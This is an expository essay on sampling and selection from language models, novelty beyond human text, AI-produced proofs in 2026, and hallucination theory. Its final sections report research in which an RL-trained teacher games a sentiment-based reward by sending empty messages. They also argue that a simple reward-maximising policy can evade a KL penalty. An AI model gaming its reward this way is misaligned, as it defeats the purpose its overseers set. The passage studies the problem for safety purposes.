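### Errors in the scorer

The formulas so far assume that the scorer recognises a correct output when it appears. If the scorer also accepts some wrong outputs, these can outnumber the correct ones it accepts when correct outputs are rare. Suppose correct outputs have a mass of one in a million and the scorer wrongly accepts one in 10,000 of the others. Out of a million samples, it accepts about one correct output and about 100 wrong ones, so about 99% of what it accepts is wrong. Drawing more samples doesn't lower this percentage,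 because both counts grow in proportion.

| Share of wrong outputs the scorer accepts | Share of accepted outputs that are correct, if s is 1 in a million |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.01% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1% |
| 1 in a million | 50% |
| 1 in 100 million | 99% |

Most accepted outputs will be correct only if the scorer's false acceptance rate is below the prior's mass on correct outputs. A weaker scorer can still be useful because it leaves fewer candidates to check. If one sample in a million is correct and the scorer wrongly accepts one in 10,000, it cuts a million candidates to about 100, which a person could read. A second checker with the same error rate would raise the share of correct outputs from about 1% to 99%, but only if the two make their mistakes independently. Two reward models trained on the same human ratings probably make some of the same mistakes.

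With a scorer that gives grades, the errors get worse as the search gets longer. The highest score among n samples goes either to an excellent output or to one that the scorer overrates, and a larger n turns up more of both. *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues, 2025) studies a softer rule that picks among the n samples at random, with probability proportional to the exponential of β times the score. At β = 0 the rule ignores the scorer, and as β grows it approaches best-of-n. In the paper's analysis and experiments, the softer rule helped against overrated outputs, especially with a poor reward model, but it gives up some of the gain from selection.

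A model can also get exam questions right simply by guessing. Answers to the AIME are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 8,192 random guesses would include the right one with probability 99.97%. The 1.5-billion-parameter model that Wu and colleagues tested scored 93.3% on the 2024 questions with that many samples, which is less than random guessing would achieve. With so many samples, the score is almost no evidence of reasoning. Wu and colleagues warn that benchmarks may check only the final answer, and that even rare false acceptances can affect results when there are many samples.

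Lean is much stricter. The checker that Adamczewski and Bloom used compiles each submission in isolation, confirms that it proves exactly the stated conjecture, rejects extra assumptions and replays the proof through Lean's core. In *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), Epoch AI says that Lean surely has bugs but expects false positives to be "exceedingly rare". thezvi reports that three of OpenAI's 722 manuscripts were withdrawn, none of which had a Lean proof.

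A scorer can also reject correct outputs, which lowers s directly. Wu and colleagues ran three related models, with 1.5, 7 and 14 billion parameters, on Minerva, a set of 272 quantitative questions. With thousands of samples per question, each model solved exactly 195. Models of such different ability are unlikely to all stop at the same number by chance, so on many of the remaining questions the scorer was probably rejecting correct answers or comparing them with wrong reference answers.

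Requiring proofs in Lean can similarly make solutions harder to find. Earlier in 2026, an OpenAI model resolved Erdős's unit distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. Its proof was 18 pages of ordinary mathematical prose. Epoch AI reports that a later Lean version was 1.2 million lines long, mainly because it had to prove a deep result missing from Lean's library. A model could have a fair chance of writing the 18 pages and almost none of writing the 1.2 million lines, and a search that accepts only Lean proofs would then miss a solution the model can readily produce.

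## What "outside the human distribution" can mean

People use "outside the human distribution" in at least five senses. The output may be a string nobody has written, a point beyond the region the training data span, something people would write only with negligible probability, something better than any person's work, or the product of an idea nobody has had. A search that finds a proof nobody had written seems to refute the weaker second premise, that a model trained on human text gives only negligible probability to outputs humans would not produce. Whether it does depends on which sense is meant.

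### A string nobody has written

A program can test whether an output is new by searching the training data for it, and nearly every long output passes. If a writer has on average ten reasonable choices for each token, there are 10^20 reasonable texts of 20 tokens. A training set of ten trillion tokens contains at most ten trillion strings of that length, one starting at each token, so it covers no more than one in ten million of them. An output can therefore pass without being a discovery. For example, "My uncle's tortoise has outlived two vets" is probably a new sentence.

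Much longer outputs are sometimes new only in this sense. In September 2026 the AI company Anthropic said that its model Claude had formalized a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean in 11 days, in 13 million lines of code. The Indian Express reports that the code follows a simplified version of Andrew Wiles's existing proof.

The test catches verbatim copying but misses paraphrased copying. In October 2025 an OpenAI manager announced that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten unsolved Erdős problems. Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that lists the problems, replied that "open" on the site means only that he doesn't know of a solution. GPT-5 had found published work that he had missed, according to The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened*.

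### Outside the convex hull

People often say that models interpolate between their training examples and cannot extrapolate beyond them. Both terms can be defined exactly using geometry. An example represented as a list of d numbers is a point in d-dimensional space. The convex hull of the data is the set of all weighted averages of these points, where the weights are nonnegative and add up to one. For two points it is the line segment between them, and for three it is a triangle. A new point counts as interpolation if it is inside the hull and extrapolation if it is outside.

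Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021), in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, argue that in more than about 100 dimensions a new sample almost never falls inside the convex hull of the data, however ordinary it is. Suppose, for example, that each of 100 coordinates varies independently on a bell curve with standard deviation 1. A new point then lies about √100 = 10 from the centre. Along the line from the centre through the new point, the positions of the data points also follow a bell curve with standard deviation 1, so a given data point extends as far as 10 with a probability of about 1 in 10^23. Even among a trillion data points, almost certainly none would extend that far. All the data would then lie on one side of a flat boundary just short of the new point. Weighted averages of the data would lie on that side too, so the new point would be outside the hull.

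Balestriero and colleagues found the same with standard image datasets, including in trained networks' internal representations of the images. Networks classify such images well, so an input being outside the hull doesn't mean that a model can't handle it.

The convex hull is a poor guide to novelty even in two dimensions. A new point on a circle lies outside the hull of any other points on the circle, including when it falls between two neighbours a millimetre apart. The pixel-by-pixel average of a cat photo and a bus photo lies inside the hull of any dataset containing both, though it doesn't look like a photo anyone would take. Text has no natural coordinates, so someone has to choose a representation, and whether a text lies inside the hull can depend on that choice.

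### Improbable for people

In the sense the weaker premise needs, an output is outside the human distribution if that distribution gives negligible total probability to it and all its equivalents. That probability is undefined until we specify who is writing, how long they have, and the date. For example, a random adult would almost never write a proof that one in twenty specialists would find in a year.

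The fact that nobody has written something is also weak evidence that nobody would. Suppose 1,000 specialists each make one serious attempt at a problem every year for 50 years, and each attempt has a 1 in 100,000 chance of success. There is a 61% chance that all 50,000 attempts fail. If a model's prior exactly matches the distribution of those attempts, 300,000 samples from it have a 95% chance of including a proof, which a sound proof checker can identify.

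That proof would be new to everybody, even though the prior contained only the human distribution. So the second premise can be true of a model while selection over its samples finds things that no person has found. The three-premise argument still holds, because people would have produced the proof in enough attempts, but it doesn't limit selection to what people have already discovered. Real specialists share habits and fashions, so their 50,000 attempts cover less ground than independent ones would, and their failure is even weaker evidence.

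### Better than any person's work

To say that an output beats every human one, someone needs a scale, such as the speed of a program. A record is the maximum of many attempts, and the maximum rises with the number of attempts. If m human attempts and n model samples come from the same distribution, and no two score the same, each of the n + m is equally likely to be the best. The model then holds the record with probability

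n / (n + m).

If model samples and human attempts are drawn independently from the same distribution, the best of a million samples has a 99% chance of beating the best of 10,000 human attempts. A superhuman result therefore doesn't require a superhuman prior. Many samples and a reliable scorer are enough, provided the model produces exceptional results about as often as humans do.

Nor does leaving the human distribution make an output better, as the chess analysis with the missing queen showed.

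### An idea nobody had

In the second edition of *The Creative Mind* (2004), the cognitive scientist Margaret Boden distinguishes three kinds of creativity. Combinational creativity joins familiar ideas in an unfamiliar way, as an analogy or a poetic image does. Exploratory creativity finds something people had overlooked, such as a new chess opening, within an accepted style or set of rules. Transformational creativity changes the rules so that people can think things the old rules excluded. Geometry without Euclid's parallel postulate is a standard example. Boden also separates ideas new to the person who has them from ideas new to history.

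Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, uses a different scheme in his talks. Interpolation averages over examples, as when a program that has seen a million pictures of cats draws another cat. Extrapolation goes beyond the examples within the same domain, and his usual example is a move that AlphaGo played in 2016. Invention would be creating a game as good as Go. He has also proposed a test: train a system on what people knew in 1911 and see whether it arrives at general relativity, as Einstein did by 1915.

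Both schemes rank ideas by depth, which differs from improbability. "Suppose that parallel lines can meet" is six words long, and a language model would readily write it. Working out the consequences for a hundred pages without a mistake is rare. A model may well give a higher probability to a radical premise than to a long, correct, conventional calculation.

It is also hard to say when an idea is new. Every new proof combines logic that people already know with some step that nobody had taken before. Mathematicians usually have to understand a proof before they can judge whether that step counts as an idea, and even then they may disagree.

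### Four cases

The table applies these senses to four cases. It omits the convex hull, which would put practically all of them outside.

| Case | New string? | Improbable for people? | Better than any person's work? | New idea? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A new but ordinary sentence | Yes | No, counting similar sentences | No | No |
| A result that joins two specialisms | Yes | For one person, yes; for the right pair, no | It may be the first answer to its question | A new combination |
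| AlphaGo's move 37 | Yes, as part of a new game | About 1 in 10,000 by AlphaGo's estimate | AlphaGo won, but a single move holds no record | A familiar type of move in an unexpected place |
| The 2026 proof of the Riemann hypothesis | Yes | Probably, at that date | Yes, as the first verified proof | Not yet known |

In 1986, the information scientist Don Swanson published a real example of combining two specialisms. One group of medical papers reported that fish oil makes blood less viscous. Another reported that people with Raynaud's syndrome, whose fingers turn cold and white, tend to have unusually viscous blood. The two groups hardly cited each other. Swanson suggested that fish oil might help people with Raynaud's, and a small controlled trial later found a benefit for some patients.

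Suppose a result has two halves, and the human distribution is a mixture of individual specialists who each know one half. Every sample comes from a single specialist, so the full result has almost no probability, and drawing more samples does not change that. If the distribution instead consists of pairs of specialists who talk to each other, the result could have high probability. A model trained on both specialists' papers may resemble the pair more than the mixture. If it produces each half with probability 1 in 100, independently, it combines them in about 1 in 10,000 samples.

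The Go move has a similar number. In March 2016, on move 37 of its second game against the Korean champion Lee Sedol, AlphaGo placed a stone where strong players would hardly have considered playing. DeepMind had trained AlphaGo's model of human play on about 30 million positions from strong players' online games, and the model gave the move a probability of about 1 in 10,000. The position had almost certainly never come up before, so that figure is an estimate of how often such players would choose the move at the speed of an ordinary game. A professional with a week to study the position might have chosen it much more often.

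At 1 in 10,000, 30,000 samples from the model of human play would include the move with probability 95%, so it was well within reach of selection. People lacked a reason to prefer it. AlphaGo judged positions with a network that had learned from games the program played against itself, and its search came to favour the move. The human prior supplied enough mass, and the scorer came from somewhere else. (Professionals have since studied Go programs closely, so a model of today's players would probably give such moves a higher probability.)

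### The mathematics of 2026

The mathematician Kit Yates suggests in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) that the proof may be mathematics' move 37 moment. The proof followed two other results that people cite as discoveries beyond human reach, but the three do not have the same standing.

In May 2026, an OpenAI model disproved Erdős's unit distance conjecture, 80 years after he posed the problem. Erdős believed that no arrangement of n points has many more pairs at distance exactly one than a suitably scaled square grid, and the model found arrangements that do. According to Lean's website, people working with AI produced a long Lean version of the proof in July.

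The results in the October release vary in reliability. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts on 7 October because a sign error in one invalidated an argument the other two relied on. It also revised 14 others to fix proofs, statements, hypotheses and citations, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI's AI solving problems that stumped researchers*. About 42% of the main results (300) have Lean proofs. Andrew Sutherland of MIT expects most of the rest to be correct or repairable, but thinks some contain errors, possibly serious ones, as Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports. He also wants OpenAI to publish the problems the model failed to solve.

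The release includes a proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis. The original Riemann hypothesis, from 1859, is that every zero of the zeta function, apart from the negative even integers, has real part exactly 1/2. These zeros are complex numbers that control how evenly the primes are spread. The quasi-Riemann hypothesis is the weaker claim that no zero has real part above some fixed number below 1. Mathematicians had never proved this for any such number, and OpenAI's model proved it for 7/8.

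On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the full Riemann Hypothesis that he had made with Claude, in 17 million lines of Lean. The next day the Lean Focused Research Organization and the Mathlib Initiative certified that the formal statement and the proof were correct. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic's Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that they had run several independently written checkers on the proof. International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) adds that two independent tools matched the theorem against the standard definition in Lean's library. The certificate contradicts Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems*, which reported that nobody outside the team had confirmed that the code states the real problem.

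The proof of the classical hypothesis is correct unless several checkers share a flaw. The certificate does not cover Alpöge's claim to have proved a generalised version. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a million dollars for a solution, has not decided whether to award the prize. Its rules require publication and two years of scrutiny.

Few people expected the proof this soon. In *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes Yudkowsky as saying that only a week earlier, forecasters had expected it in 2035.

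### Would a person have found it?

Brian Conrey, a leading specialist on the hypothesis, told the news agency AFP that he didn't think any human was about to find this proof (Gulf News, *Anthropic researcher claims Claude helped solve 167-year-old maths mystery*). He had read only Alpöge's four-page note at that point, and he expected simpler proofs to exist.

The main evidence on the other side is a rival manuscript by Alessandro Masullo, which became public on the same day. Business Today's *Anthropic's Claude AI takes on 167 year old maths mystery* reports that Masullo had worked on the problem for nearly 12 years without AI. His 940-page draft is, by his own account, far from ready, and TechRadar's *Claude may have cracked a $1 million math problem* reports that several people have since used AI to find possible problems in it. If Masullo can repair it, at least one person was already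 close to a proof, though a different one from Claude's. If he can't, Conrey's judgement looks better, but it still covers only the near future, and nobody can say what mathematicians would have found by 2100.

The length of Claude's proof is not evidence that it was beyond human reach. According to Defector's *If AI Can Kill Math, Can It Kill Something More Important?*, other people soon cut the proof from 17 million lines to 300,000, and to 76,000 with aggressive compression. The original was one clumsy proof among many possible ones, and Alpöge said its code was "full of garbage".

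### Known techniques or new ideas

Jonathan Keating, a mathematician at Oxford, says OpenAI's quasi-Riemann proof uses "a lot of things that people had toyed with" but perhaps lacked the courage, foresight or mental capacity to put together (Hindustan Times, *AI has conquered mathematics' greatest challenge*). In Boden's terms that is combinational creativity, probably with a good deal of exploration. That doesn't make the proof minor. Alex Kontorovich of Rutgers said a human who had produced one of the October proofs would get "an instant Fields Medal" (Roberts, *'Breathtaking', 'devastating'*).

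Many mathematicians expected the full hypothesis to need more. In March 2026 Terence Tao said it would almost certainly take either a new type of mathematics or a new connection between two unconnected areas, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*. In Boden's terms, the first would be transformational and the second combinational.

It isn't yet clear whether either happened. Keating's first impression is that Claude's proof has completely different ingredients from the quasi-Riemann one. James Maynard, also at Oxford, says it is too early to tell how much of it is deep theory-building and how much uses existing techniques. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London, who helped to verify it, says mathematicians know the proof is correct but don't know what the proof is. Sutherland told Eisenstadt and Metz, in *Anthropic researcher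 claims AI helped solve 150-year-old Riemann hypothesis*, that the proof builds on the work of many earlier mathematicians, which would be true of almost any proof.

In *An Atlas of the Riemann Proof*, the neuroscientist Tony Zador tried to measure how widely the proof ranges by using Claude to sort the steps of five Lean proofs, three of them found by people, into 35 fields of mathematics. The Riemann proof was spread over the equivalent of 12 fields, and 29% of the links between its steps joined two different fields. Both figures were the highest of the five. This fits the idea of a search that joins specialisms.

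It is weak evidence, though. Zador stresses that he is not a mathematician and that a program did the sorting from file names and the names of results. Lean's standard library is also the only direct dependency of Alpöge's code, so the code had to include proofs of any background the library lacks, and some of its breadth may come from those gaps. Zador also writes that, as far as mathematicians can yet tell, the proof needed no new kind of mathematics. Maynard is more cautious, and he is better placed to judge.

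Reading the accompanying paper may not settle such questions either. The Indian Express reports that a preprint examined another OpenAI result, the September solution of the Navier–Stokes problem about fluid flow, and argued that the Lean proof did not match the argument in OpenAI's paper. A mathematician who searched that paper for new ideas might be studying a different proof from the one the computer checked.

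That result also shows how hard it can be to trace an idea's source. Tristan Buckmaster, who had been working on the problem with Alpöge, says OpenAI reached its answer by the route the two had been following. Others allege that OpenAI used unpublished work that mathematicians had shared with its AI tools. OpenAI denies any wrongdoing, as ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Him Solve Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports. If an idea can reach a model through private conversations, its absence from the published literature doesn't show that no human had it.

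A stricter standard requires new questions. Häggström (2026), in *On creativity, the Riemann hypothesis, powers of two and the death machine*, recounts a colleague's argument that AI lacks genuine creativity because it has never posed a question on a par with the Riemann hypothesis. Häggström considers this moving the goalposts, and it is when used as an objection to the proof. But the distinction predates these results, since Boden and Hassabis had both long before put the invention of new frameworks in a separate category. AI may already have posed new questions, though the evidence is slight. Several mathematicians suspect that the model posed some of the questions in OpenAI's October release, because they doubt that anyone at the company would have thought of questions so specific or so contrary to expert opinion. OpenAI did not answer *Scientific American*'s query about this, according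 to Infobae.

De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, object on different grounds. They argue that a proof has to be intelligible to people and give them insight, so the Lean code does not qualify. On that definition, selection can establish a result with certainty without finding a proof of it. This matters a great deal for mathematics, but selection only needs a checker that can recognise the code as correct.

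### What the results don't isolate

All of these systems had more than a prior learned from human text. OpenAI and Anthropic also train their models by reinforcement learning, which moves the prior away from what the model learned from people before anyone samples from it. So we can't tell from a success whether the original prior gave the solution enough probability or the later training did.

The companies have disclosed little about the search effort. OpenAI said that the average result in the October release took computing power equivalent to about three hours of ChatGPT Pro's thinking. It did not publish the prompts, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. Its model worked on Navier–Stokes for about 88 hours, an effort *The Guardian* put at $15 million and 10,000 AI systems, as Business Today reports.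 Alpöge and Claude spent about six weeks on the Riemann hypothesis. These figures don't include the number of independent attempts or the chance that one succeeds, so nobody can calculate the probability mass from them.

People also steered some of the work. Alpöge chose the approach to the Riemann hypothesis and directed Claude towards a simpler version of the problem that he already understood. Claude then supplied key steps that he had not mastered. In *Initial Thoughts on RH*, the number theorist Frank Calegari, writing as Persiflage (2026), says he does not know how much of Alpöge's success came from Alpöge's skill with AI and how much from better models and more computing power. He guesses that both played a part. Anthropic gives an example with less steering. In August, Claude was asked to work on the hypothesis itself and, as a by-product, improved a known result about the zeta function.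 Anthropic presents that result as an extension of mathematicians' ideas.

The 2026 results are strong evidence that AI systems produce correct mathematics that nobody had written, some of which specialists did not expect from anyone soon. A test of selection over a purely human prior would need a fixed number of samples, a checker, and a model trained only to predict human text from before a known date. The successes so far come from much more complicated set-ups.

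### Human data that people did not write

Such a test would also need text that people wrote, which is getting harder to find. *Mapping the Increasing Use of LLMs in Scientific Papers* (Liang et al., 2024) estimated that by early 2024 language models had substantially modified up to 17.5% of the sentences in computer science abstracts. Similarly, chess databases have long included games between engines.

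Formal mathematics has changed faster. Understanding AI estimates that the 17 million lines of the Riemann proof probably exceed all the Lean code people have ever written. A developer who now trains a model on all public Lean code will therefore train it mostly on AI output. OpenAI released its October manuscripts under an open-source licence, so they will probably end up in training data too. If a later model solves a problem with a method from one of the manuscripts, the method will have come from its "human" data, although perhaps no human thought of it.

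Filtering out AI-written text removes only part of AI's influence, because people also learn from AI results, as Go professionals learned from AlphaGo, and then write about them. A prior learned purely from people would have to come from text written before people had anything to learn from AI systems, which for most subjects probably means before about 2022.

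## Why a trained model gives probability to things nobody wrote

Under the weaker form of the second premise, a model trained on human text gives only negligible probability to outputs humans would not produce. Training works against this because it heavily penalizes the model for giving very low probability to text that later appears. No training set contains everything people might write, so a model can predict new text well only if it gives substantial probability to outputs that were not in its training data. Some of that probability goes to things people would eventually have written, and the rest to things they never would.

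### The cost of a zero

During training, developers score each prediction by its *log loss*, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that came next. The loss is 0.69 nats for a probability of 0.5, 4.6 for one in a hundred and 20.7 for one in a billion. For a probability of zero the loss is infinite, so giving zero to a single token that then appeared would outweigh good predictions everywhere else.

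A model's average log loss on human text is the unpredictability of the text itself, which no model can remove, plus the KL divergence of the human distribution from the model, which training reduces. This divergence is infinite if the model gives zero probability to something people write. Giving a little probability to something people never write adds little to the divergence, because it takes only a little probability away from everything else.

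*RL, but Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) proves with a two-outcome example that KL divergence can be tiny in one direction and infinite in the other. Suppose people always answer a certain question politely, while a model answers it politely with probability 0.995 and with an insult otherwise. The divergence of the people from the model is ln(1/0.995), or about 0.005 nats, close to the minimum of zero. The divergence of the model from the people is infinite. So reinforcement learning with a KL penalty can keep a system very close to the model while the system's divergence from the people is infinite. Selection over a thousand samples from the model would have at least one insult to choose from with probability 99%, though people never answer with one.

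More data shrinks the excess probability without removing it. After 10,000 answers, all polite, Laplace's rule of succession still gives a 1 in 10,002 chance that the next one won't be polite.

A model could also get a low loss on its training text by memorising it. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, point out that a model that repeats randomly chosen training documents makes no errors if the documents contain none. But it fails at the goal of matching the distribution the documents came from, and its loss on the first new document would be infinite. Developers usually train a large model on each passage only once or a few times, so the training loss mostly measures how well the model predicts text it has not yet been trained on.

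### How much to keep for the unseen

The *missing mass* of a sample is the probability that the next draw from the same source will be something the sample does not contain. The Good-Turing estimate of it, which Alan Turing devised and I. J. Good published in 1953, is the number of items that occur exactly once divided by the number of draws. If 2,000 items occur exactly once in 10,000 draws, the estimated missing mass is 20%.

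If we set aside one of the 10,000 draws at random, there is a 20% chance that it doesn't appear among the other 9,999, because 2,000 of the draws occur only once. The next draw has almost the same chance of being new. The typical error of this estimate shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of draws, so here it is about one percentage point.

The missing mass can be small even when many items are missing. *The Statistical Compass* (2026) recounts an analysis of Shakespeare's vocabulary, which found that he probably knew at least 35,000 words that he never used in his surviving works. He used about 14,400 words exactly once in a total of roughly 885,000, so the Good-Turing estimate of the missing mass, the combined probability of all the words he didn't use, is only 1.6%.

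Log loss penalizes a model for reserving too much or too little probability for unseen items. Suppose 20% of new items are unseen. For models that reserve different shares, the table shows the part of the average loss that depends on the share.

| Share kept for unseen items | Average loss in nats |
|---|---|
| 0 | infinite |
| 1 in a million | 2.76 |
| 1% | 0.93 |
| 20% | 0.50 |
| 50% | 0.69 |

The loss is lowest when the share of probability the model keeps for unseen text equals the missing mass. Keeping too much adds fairly little to the loss, but keeping far too little adds a lot.

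Older language models, which counted short sequences of words, used an explicit rule to set how much probability went to unseen sequences. *On the information rate of phones, syllables and words* (2026) describes a common one. Suppose a phrase occurs ten times in the training text, followed six times by one word, three times by another and once by a third. The rule subtracts a discount, say 0.75, from each count before dividing by ten. The three words get probabilities of 0.525, 0.225 and 0.025, which leaves 0.225 for words that never followed the phrase. The model divides this remainder according to how often words follow a shorter version of the phrase, and at the last step it keeps a little for words that occur nowhere in the training text.

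In real text, known contexts are followed by new tokens somewhat more often than the Good-Turing estimate predicts. *Forking* (2026) recorded which tokens followed each context in 49.7 million tokens of text, then measured how often a known context was followed by a token new to it in another 49.1 million. The estimate correctly tracked how novelty falls as contexts become more common, but it was too low overall. This is partly because a text keeps returning to its own subject, so its words are not independent draws.

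The size of the reserve doesn't determine how it is distributed among unseen things. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) constructs a model that memorises its training data and spreads the estimated missing mass evenly over all possible unseen statements. This model reserves the right amount, but it is almost as useless as the typist with 27 keys. A model gets a lower log loss by putting the reserve on the unseen things that actually turn up. If only one in a million of the possible statements is plausible, moving the whole 20% onto the plausible ones lowers the average loss by 0.2 × ln(1,000,000), or 2.8 nats.

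A neural network needs no separate rule to give probability to sentences nobody has written. It uses the same parameters in every context, so a change that makes one sentence more likely also makes many related sentences more likely, including unwritten ones. Experiments are needed to measure how often these related sentences are correct.

### New truths and new falsehoods

The probability on unseen outputs covers false statements as well as true ones, and in some settings nearly all of it is on false ones. A language model *hallucinates* when it produces a plausible falsehood. Kalai and Vempala prove that a good predictor must do this at a certain rate, even if every document it learned from is true.

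Their proof concerns arbitrary facts, which no rule could supply. Their example is that a certain woman ate a tuna sandwich at a certain restaurant last Tuesday. They assume that such statements have far more false versions than true ones, and that the training data give no reason to think one unseen statement likelier to be true than another. They also assume that the model is *calibrated*, which means that if it gives each of a group of statements the same probability, that probability is right on average for the group. With probability at least 99%, the model's hallucination rate is then at least

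(share of facts seen exactly once) − (miscalibration) − 300 × (facts / possible falsehoods) − 7/√n,

where n is the number of training documents. With a hundred million documents, 20% of facts seen once, perfect calibration and a trillion falsehoods for every fact, the rate is at least 19.9%. The reasoning is that a calibrated model has to give the unseen facts roughly their due, and since it can't tell them from the falsehoods, it gives most of that probability to falsehoods.

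Training on log loss makes a model at least approximately calibrated. If the model gave too little probability to everything it considers likely, multiplying those probabilities by a common factor and rescaling would lower the loss, so training should already have done this. Kalai and colleagues stress that this applies to base models. A program that looks up a fixed set of questions, does sums with a calculator and otherwise answers "I don't know" never hallucinates, but it predicts text badly. Their version of the theorem also covers prompts. A birthday has 364 wrong answers, and if 20% of the birthdays in a hundred million training examples appear exactly once, a calibrated model gets at least 18% wrong.

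Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, show that calibration is not essential. They call the probability a model gives to statements outside its training data its innovation rate. Suppose a million statements are unseen and at most 1,000 of them are true. A model that spreads this probability over many unseen statements covers mostly falsehoods, and one that concentrates it on a few has probably picked false ones. Their bound implies that, with probability at least 99%, at least 90% of the probability given to unseen statements is on false ones. In this setting, a model avoids hallucination entirely only if it gives no probability to unseen statements.

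Das and Srivastava trained word-counting models on 2,350 short customer reviews. The larger the share of a model's outputs that did not appear in the data, the larger the share that judges did not accept as possible reviews, whether the judge was a person or one of four language models. The models they trained were very crude, though, and they say it remains unclear whether the relationship holds for modern models.

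All these results assume that the unseen statements look alike, but for many subjects they don't. There are about half a trillion true statements of the form "a is less than b" with whole numbers up to a million, and no corpus contains more than a small fraction of them. A model that has learned to compare numbers can still give nearly all its probability to true ones. Kalai and Vempala make this distinction and say there is no statistical reason for a model to hallucinate about facts that follow from rules. They ask how inventing a book title differs from writing a true inequality that nobody has written before. People know that they can make up the inequality but not the book.

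*Agnostic Language Identification and Generation* (2026) defines successful generation as producing a valid string that does not occur in the sample, which is close to what a search for discoveries needs. Das and Srivastava recount a 2024 theorem by Jon Kleinberg and Sendhil Mullainathan on a related task. A learner that sees only valid strings from an unknown language can eventually produce new strings that are all valid, even when it could never identify the language exactly. The theorem does not cover how long this takes or how interesting the strings are.

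Rules settle whether a proof of an open problem is correct, but knowing the rules does not tell anyone which steps to take. A model with a high hallucination rate on such a problem can still produce a proof if it gives correct proofs enough probability for sampling to find one, because a proof checker discards the failures. Das and Srivastava suggest something similar when they describe hallucination as innovation without feedback. Arbitrary facts can only be checked against an outside record. A thousand or so guesses at a stranger's birthday will almost certainly include the right date, but identifying it requires a source such as a birth register.

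### Behaviour nobody demonstrated

Cohen and colleagues go further and ask what even an ideal imitator could learn to exclude. Their imitator starts with a collection of hypotheses, each a computer program that predicts the next action of the demonstrators, the people being imitated. A program's starting weight halves with every extra bit of length, so simpler hypotheses start with more weight. After each action, the imitator uses Bayes' rule to multiply each program's weight by the probability the program gave to that action. Its prediction is the weighted average of all the programs' predictions. Ray Solomonoff proposed this method, now called Solomonoff induction, in the 1960s.

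When something happens for the first time, such as a conversation reaching its 10,000th message, the theorem implies that the imitator will give a noticeable probability to any behaviour that is simple to describe, even if the demonstrators would never show it.

1. Take any program in the collection. Write an altered copy that makes the same predictions until the unprecedented event, and from then on predicts some new behaviour, such as replying only "yes".
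2. The altered copy is longer by the description of the event, the description of the behaviour and a little code to join them. If that comes to 20 bits, its starting weight is 2^−20 of the original's, or about one in a million.
3. Before the event, the two programs make identical predictions. Every update therefore multiplies both weights by the same factor, and the ratio stays at 2^−20 however much data the imitator sees.
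4. Every program in the collection has such a copy, so the altered copies together hold at least 2^−20 of the total weight.
5. When the event happens, the imitator therefore follows the new behaviour with a probability of at least about one in a million.

Three million samples from that point on would have a 95% chance of including the behaviour. The 20-bit penalty also applies only once, so it is the same for a thousand replies of "yes" as for a few. Once the first replies have followed the new pattern, the altered copies gain weight and the imitator predicts that the pattern will continue.

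Cohen and colleagues worry particularly about one simple kind of behaviour, doing whatever earns the most reward. "Maximise the sum of the rewards" is a short description, even if carrying it out takes great skill and does great harm. A KL penalty that keeps a system near the imitator therefore gives little protection, because the harmful policy differs from the imitator by only a modest number of bits. More training data makes simple unprecedented events rarer, but extremely slowly. Cohen and colleagues compare this with self-driving cars, which keep encountering road conditions missing from even enormous datasets.

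The same reasoning applies to discoveries. A program that searches exhaustively for a proof of a given theorem and prints the first valid one is also fairly short, and Solomonoff induction penalizes a program's length but not its running time. An ideal imitator would therefore give some probability to correct proofs of any provable theorem. That probability could be far too small to matter, since the program has to include a proof checker, and no real network could run the search.

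### A teacher who says nothing

Cohen and colleagues tested part of the argument on the base version of Mixtral-8x7B, an open language model. In a simulated conversation, a system they trained by reinforcement learning wrote a teacher's lines, and Mixtral wrote a student's. A small program rated how positive the student's replies were, from 0 to 1, and this rating was the reward. Each conversation lasted 256 tokens, over which the teacher's total KL divergence from Mixtral was limited to either 10 or 20 nats.

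With 20 nats, the teacher learned to send empty messages. The student then replied with empty messages too, and the program rated each one as neutral, which earned 0.5. Nearly all the divergence came at the start, as in the theorem, because after a few empty exchanges Mixtral itself predicted more of them, so further empty messages added almost no divergence. The teacher also switched from double to single line spacing, which fitted more empty replies into the conversation. With 10 nats, it used the same strategy with moderate success.

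A third language model, GPT-3.5, then compared pairs of transcripts.

| Comparison | Judged better | Judged more complex or unpredictable |
|---|---|---|
| Mixtral against the 10-nat teacher | Mixtral, 84.7% | Mixtral, 71.0% |
| Mixtral against the 20-nat teacher | Mixtral, 88.7% | Mixtral, 96.0% |
| 10-nat against 20-nat teacher | 10-nat, 82.3% | 10-nat, 85.7% |

A budget of 10 nats is enough to move all the probability onto a set of outputs that originally had a total probability of 1 in 22,000. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations has a teacher who repeatedly doesn't reply to remarks like "I didn't want to bother you". If they are right, the model gave the silent teacher more probability than its frequency among people. Making the conversations longer with the same total budget made the empty replies no rarer with 10 nats and more frequent with 20, which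 fits the idea that switching to silence uses up part of the budget only once.

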